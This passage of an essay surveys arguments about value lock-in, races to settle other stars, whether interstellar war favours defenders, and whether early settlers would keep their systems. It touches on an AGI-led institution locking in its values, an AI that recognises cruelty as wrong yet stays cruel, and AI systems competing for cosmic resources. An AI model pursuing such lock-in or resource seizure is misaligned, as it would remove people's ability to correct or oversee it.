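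A civilisation that only wanted to outlive the Earth could stay in a few neighbouring star systems. It might also send machines to bring resources home without founding independent settlements, though this would waste much of what they collected. Finnveden and colleagues argue that even a civilisation spread across many galaxies could keep its values, because each expedition would leave with the same stable values and keep to them. If two of these civilisations met after developing different ways of pursuing their goals, they could settle the differences by rules that their founders had written in advance and that both had preserved perfectly.

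For this to work, each expedition would have to interpret its values correctly on its own. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution with very complex goals would probably prefer a central interpreter, because separate interpreters might drift apart and come into conflict. Distant settlements could not consult a central interpreter in time, so their own interpreters would have to keep reaching compatible answers after millions of years of different experiences.

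The safeguards would also have to work almost everywhere. If a civilisation had a million settlements, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of drifting, the chance that at least one would drift would be about 63%. One drifted settlement might do little harm if the others could contain it, but it could matter a great deal if it was free to expand.

Even identical values do not guarantee agreement. Two copies of a ruler who each think "I should be in charge" have the same values but want incompatible things. Finnveden and colleagues recognise this problem with copied human brains, since people care partly about their own happiness, not just happiness in general. The founders would need to choose goals that all the copies could share. Agreed rules would help only while both sides still valued obeying them, so they could resolve differences in method but not bring back a settlement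 that had rejected its founders' aims.

### Moral convergence and alien civilisations

Finnveden and colleagues concede that institutions that think seriously about philosophy might all end up behaving similarly, whatever values they began with. This could happen if there are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's opinion, as moral realists believe, and careful thinkers discover them. It could also happen through "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the idea that someone who decides to compromise gains evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere in a vast universe will do the same, which may give all of them a reason to respect one another's values.

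If values converged in this way, their claim that many different sets of values could last would hold only for institutions that refused to pursue some philosophical questions. The future might still be stable, but early choices would have less effect on what it contained.

Moral truths would bring this about only if institutions discovered them and cared about them. An AI system might conclude that cruelty is wrong and continue being cruel because its goals did not depend on moral truth. Hanson also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far, so he is sceptical that it will in the future. A single powerful institution that refused to reflect could prevent complete convergence.

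Alien civilisations could disrupt even a society that had eliminated drift and all its rivals on Earth. Hanson expects humanity's descendants to meet "grabby" aliens in roughly a billion years. These are civilisations that expand quickly and visibly change whatever they reach. In the posts collected as *Our Future*, he argues that humans appeared surprisingly early in the universe's history, given how long many stars will last. Grabby aliens would explain this, because once they had filled space, no new civilisation could arise there. He estimates that they appear about once per million galaxies and expand at roughly half the speed of light. At that speed, they would occupy much of the region from which anyone could have seen them coming, which would help explain why we see none.

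This estimate rests on very little evidence, chiefly the date humanity appeared and the absence of visible aliens. If it is right, a power on Earth could not count on keeping its values forever, but it could still keep them for a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues count values as locked in even if they change after a billion years, provided that the lock-in substantially affects how valuable the long-term future is. They also cite a 2022 model by Cook suggesting that we will probably not even see another civilisation for billions of years.

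If two civilisations met, the outcome would depend on whether either could take or destroy what the other held. A civilisation that survived long enough might become safe from outsiders, because the expansion of space is expected to put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach in about 150 billion years. An institution that controlled all the galaxies in its own cluster by then would never meet a civilisation from outside it.

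## Whether the first settlers of other star systems would keep them

An institution could hold a cluster of galaxies forever only if it, or settlers loyal to it, took the cluster's stars and kept them. Settlement could make some things permanent without locking in values, so three outcomes need to be distinguished.

One power might win control of the Earth and then spread to other stars. Its settlements would all start with the same values, and would keep them if its safeguards against drift worked. Alternatively, many independent groups might spread too far apart to ever coordinate. "AGI and Lock-in" counts this as lock-in, although it would fix only the absence of a common authority. Each group might also permanently keep the stars it reached first. That would settle who owns what, but the owners could still trade their stars, give them away or change their minds about how to use them.

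Only the victory of a single power would fix one set of values everywhere. Even if permanent borders divided the galaxy, its inhabitants could keep changing their laws and religions for as long as they lived there.

### Ownership that never changes hands

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill argues that the first settlers of other star systems could keep them permanently. He is responding to the view that, extinction aside, the effects of anything done today will fade over millions of years.

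Conquest is one reason the first settlers might not keep their star systems. Castles and trenches favoured defenders for a while, but attackers eventually found ways to overcome them. MacAskill points out that this pattern would end at technological maturity, because there would be no new weapons left to invent. If defence-dominance held at that point, meaning that territory took far fewer resources to hold than to seize, even weak owners could keep what they had. He thinks widespread space settlement might lead to defence-dominance.

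MacAskill expects that the way people first divided up the stars would then strongly influence who ended up with them, even after later trades and gifts. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement began would hold almost all resources indefinitely. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A principled rule might do better, but a mistake in it could last just as long. For example, dividing the Milky Way's roughly 250 billion stars equally among everyone alive today would give each person about 30 and leave nothing for future generations or digital people.

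He also thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI starts to speed up technology. He estimates that the Sun's total energy output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each spacecraft would carry an AGI and tiny robots that could build an industrial base on arrival.

Armstrong and Sandberg had reached a similar figure, which gave *Eternity in six hours* (2013) its title. They assumed a self-copying machine weighing 30 grams, and noted that a one-gram acorn can already build a large structure. Most of the launch weight would be fuel for slowing down. A craft with an antimatter rocket would weigh about 5 kg and travel at 99% of the speed of light, while one with a nuclear fission rocket would weigh about 35 tonnes and travel at 50%.

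Six hours of the Sun's output is more energy than humanity would use in 10 billion years at today's rate. Only someone who had already built a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, could easily supply that much energy for the launches.

### Races between unequal groups

The first settlers might all come from the same group. Sandberg considered two groups that start from the same place at the same time, each knowing the other's plans. The richer group can send probes of the same weight to the same destinations and spend its extra energy on speed. A modest advantage in resources is then enough for it to reach every destination first.

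The poorer group could concentrate on a few destinations and send faster probes there than the richer group does. If the richer group found out, it could do the same and still win those races, though it might have to give up some other targets. The poorer group therefore has a strong reason to keep its plans secret. It would also benefit from any limit on speed. Dust and radiation destroy probes that travel too fast, and once both groups had reached the safe limit, extra energy would no longer help the richer one. The outcome might then depend on who launched first or whose probe happened to survive.

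A probe launched later may arrive first if it is faster. At half the speed of light, a trip to a star 10 light-years away would take 20 years, so a group that waited a year for better engines would arrive sooner only if they raised the speed by more than 5%. Sandberg finds that for probes already travelling at nearly the speed of light to a galaxy a billion light-years away, an improvement of about one part in a billion would justify the same wait. Groups might therefore hold back until their technology stopped improving. The richer group would win a race that started then, so the poorer one has a reason to launch early and in secret.

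Sandberg assumes that nobody can take resources that someone else has claimed. He reasons that a defender could destroy the resources instead of surrendering them, leaving the invader with nothing to show for the attack. This threat would deter an invader who wanted the resources, but not one who mainly wanted the defender gone.

### Controlling departures

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution might have to prevent unauthorised space travel, since anyone who got beyond its reach could build a rival civilisation. They add that such travel would probably stop mattering once the institution had sent out its own settlers and controlled every resource that others could reach.

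Policing departures could get harder as the economy grew. A 5 kg probe at 99% of the speed of light carries energy equal to roughly 2–3% of the world's annual electricity generation, so such a launch would be hard to hide today. But the Sun emits that much energy in about seven billionths of a second, so in a solar system full of solar collectors, a rogue operator might divert it unnoticed. Fugitives could also leave in a slow spacecraft, but they would need tens of thousands of years to reach the nearest star, and the institution's faster probes could get there first.

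The institution would want to control departures whether or not territory was easy to defend. If it was easy to defend, fugitives who had settled somewhere might be impossible to dislodge, and a single escape would permanently end the institution's monopoly. If it was hard to defend, the fugitives might come back and attack. Settling everything first would remove both dangers, but it would also add many distant settlements whose values might drift.

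### War between galaxies

Much of this depends on whether settled territory would be easy to defend. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, examined the question in November 2025, and Rob Wiblin recounted his analysis in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours. Millidge imagined a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are about 2.5 million light-years apart. Each galaxy belongs to a single civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars and has invented everything useful. He assumed nothing travels faster than light.

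Lasers would give no warning, because the first light to reach the defenders would be the attack itself. But the attackers would see their targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could still hit stars and planets, which move predictably, but not a habitat that occasionally changes course. Millidge therefore thinks a cautious civilisation would draw the hydrogen out of its stars and use it to fuel billions of moving habitats. This would waste some energy, and minds spread over such distances would think more slowly than closely packed ones.

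Projectiles could correct their aim as they approached. At 90% of the speed of light, each kilogram would carry about as much energy as a 28-megaton bomb. The light from their launch would arrive before they did, so the defenders might see them coming. The defenders could then push a projectile slightly off course and burn out its sensors, after which it would probably never hit anything because space is so empty.

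An invasion fleet would have to slow down by pointing its exhaust at the defenders, which would make a surprise attack difficult. Wiblin notes that the braking could be visible for thousands of years. Any invaders who survived would then face defenders with their whole industry at hand, while the invaders' own supplies were millions of light-years away.

Millidge concludes that attacking a prepared galaxy would use up far more resources than the attacker could gain. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would end up with more of them if it stayed at home. He allows that an attacker might still hate the other civilisation enough to attack at a loss, or might attack a young one before it had prepared.

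An anonymous physics critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, disputes several of the steps but considers the conclusion probably right. Millidge had suggested hiding important equipment behind black holes, but their gravity bends light around them and can focus it on whatever is behind. The critique also calculates that deflecting a million-tonne projectile enough to make it miss would take about 10²⁰ joules in the last hour or so, so a small nudge would not be enough. But launching that projectile at 90% of the speed of light would take about a million times as much energy, so the defender would keep a very large advantage.

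A more damaging criticism is that Millidge assumed two equally strong sides. The claim that first settlers keep what they take also has to hold for new colonies, which would be far weaker than an established power.

### War between neighbouring stars

Millidge's strongest result concerns galaxies rather than the star systems in MacAskill's argument. Millidge thinks defenders would still have an advantage between neighbouring solar systems, but only a small one.

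The way light spreads helps to explain the difference. Even a perfect laser beam widens as it travels, an effect called diffraction. The radius of the spot it makes is

spot radius = 1.22 × wavelength × distance / aperture,

where the aperture is the width of the laser, or of a group of lasers working as one. Suppose an attacker uses light with a wavelength of one micrometre and wants to hit a circle 300 km in radius. The table compares an attack from 10 light-years away with one from Andromeda. Its third row assumes that the target changed its speed by one metre per second just after the attacker last saw it, and that the attacker fires one shot per second until it has covered everywhere the target could be. For simplicity, it ignores gravity.

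| | From 10 light-years | From 2.5 million light-years |
|---|---|---|
| Aperture needed | about 400 km | about 100 million km |
| Age of the aiming information when the beam hits | 20 years | 5 million years |
| Time needed to cover every possible position | about 7 weeks | almost 9 billion years |
| Longest warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | about 13 months | about 280,000 years |

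An aperture of 100 million km would span two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and all its parts would have to be synchronized. By comparison, an aperture of 400 km would be a modest project for anyone with a Dyson swarm. If such a laser used 1% of the Sun's output, it would light the target circle about 10 billion times as brightly as sunlight lights the Earth. Habitats that move would still be harder to hit than planets, but moving would no longer make them safe.

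Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, is more confident in the defenders. He guesses that a star system with a Dyson swarm could hold off an attacker that used five times as many resources as the defenders, and perhaps 20 times as many. Clouds of debris could absorb the first shots and give the defenders warning of more. The defenders could also repair the damage while the attacker waited years to find out whether the strike had worked. But he expects attackers to have the advantage for roughly the first 20 years, before the settlers have built a swarm.

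None of these figures comes from a detailed model of a war, but they suggest that a group that reached a star a few years before a stronger rival could still lose it. Millidge himself expects short wars between factions that reach a galaxy at about the same time, so the lasting division of a galaxy might be the one that existed when those wars ended.

### Whether the contest would be over before anyone left

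Stone doubts that the race to the stars would decide much. He describes three chances for one group to take control of humanity's future: on Earth, in the solar system and in the galaxy. He attributes about 70% of the outcome to the first and about 30% to the second, leaving almost nothing for the third. Whoever controlled the Sun's energy could launch faster probes than anyone else and interfere with rival launches.

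Stone worries most about a Dyson swarm because its solar collectors can power the mining and manufacturing that produce more collectors. In one published plan, 99% of the material arrives in the last four years of a 31-year mining effort. He estimates that if someone spent $500 million to start this process, a rival who began four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up.

Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, questioned whether space would add much to this danger. He thinks the economy could grow so much on Earth that a leading group might gain a decisive advantage without leaving the planet. Stone replied that growth on Earth must eventually reach a limit, and that a weaker group could overtake the leader by moving into space first. He accepted that Davidson might be right and that the solar system might matter very little.

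The amount of available energy gives some support to both views. The Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much energy in sunlight as humanity uses, so there is room for a great deal of growth here. The Sun, however, emits about two billion times as much as the Earth receives. A group that led on Earth could lose that lead in space, but only if it let its rivals build there. A leader strong enough to control launches could keep them out, while rivals with similar technology would be unlikely to let anyone get a four-year head start. Davidson's view therefore seems more plausible if one group pulls far ahead early, and Stone's if several groups stay close in strength.

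If either of them is right, the first group to reach the stars would usually have already won. Its ownership of the stars would result from that victory, and the values it brought would depend on how it had won and who controlled it.

### Waiting or hurrying

MacAskill would prefer to delay the division of space. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he argues that nobody yet knows how to share out the stars fairly, or whether their owners should be free to create beings that suffer. He thinks "finders keepers" is the likely default, and that decision-makers may have only a few years between realising widespread settlement is coming and seeing it happen.

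He proposes limits that governments could agree on before then. A treaty could require international approval for travel beyond the solar system, or allow such travel only for science. Some limits could take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. He would also make major new laws expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless governments renewed them. He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, and its members later negotiated permanent ones.

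Hanson fears that a strong central authority could itself lock in values, and this concern applies to any body that enforced such a delay. He raised it in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, against MacAskill's earlier suggestion that humanity might spend centuries reflecting before it spread to the stars. He accepts that competition may eventually make values converge, but guesses that this would happen much faster under a central regulator. He also suspects that many people favour regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose in competition.

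MacAskill's own reasoning strengthens this objection. Like Finnveden and colleagues, he thinks a government could use a short period of secure power to arrange a longer one. A body set up to enforce a temporary ban could do the same, even if its founding treaty had an expiry date. This would be less likely if several powers watched one another than if there were a single enforcer. But each power would have to trust that no other was preparing a secret launch, and Sandberg's race shows why the weakest might be tempted to prepare one.

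Millidge draws the opposite practical lesson, that settling early will get a civilisation a larger share if latecomers cannot take territory others already hold. Wiblin adds that a larger share for humanity would be good only if its descendants used the galaxy better than whoever might otherwise have taken it, which depends partly on whether those descendants avoid tyranny.

Because the universe is expanding, a delay of 1,000 years would put some of it out of reach, but only about the outermost 1,000 light-years of a region that extends for billions. The pressure to hurry comes almost entirely from rivals. Humanity could easily spend a few centuries debating if its only rivals were aliens whom nobody will meet for a billion years. But if the rivals are other groups of humans or AI systems in the same solar system, a group that waited even a few years could lose everything, unless all the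 others waited too.
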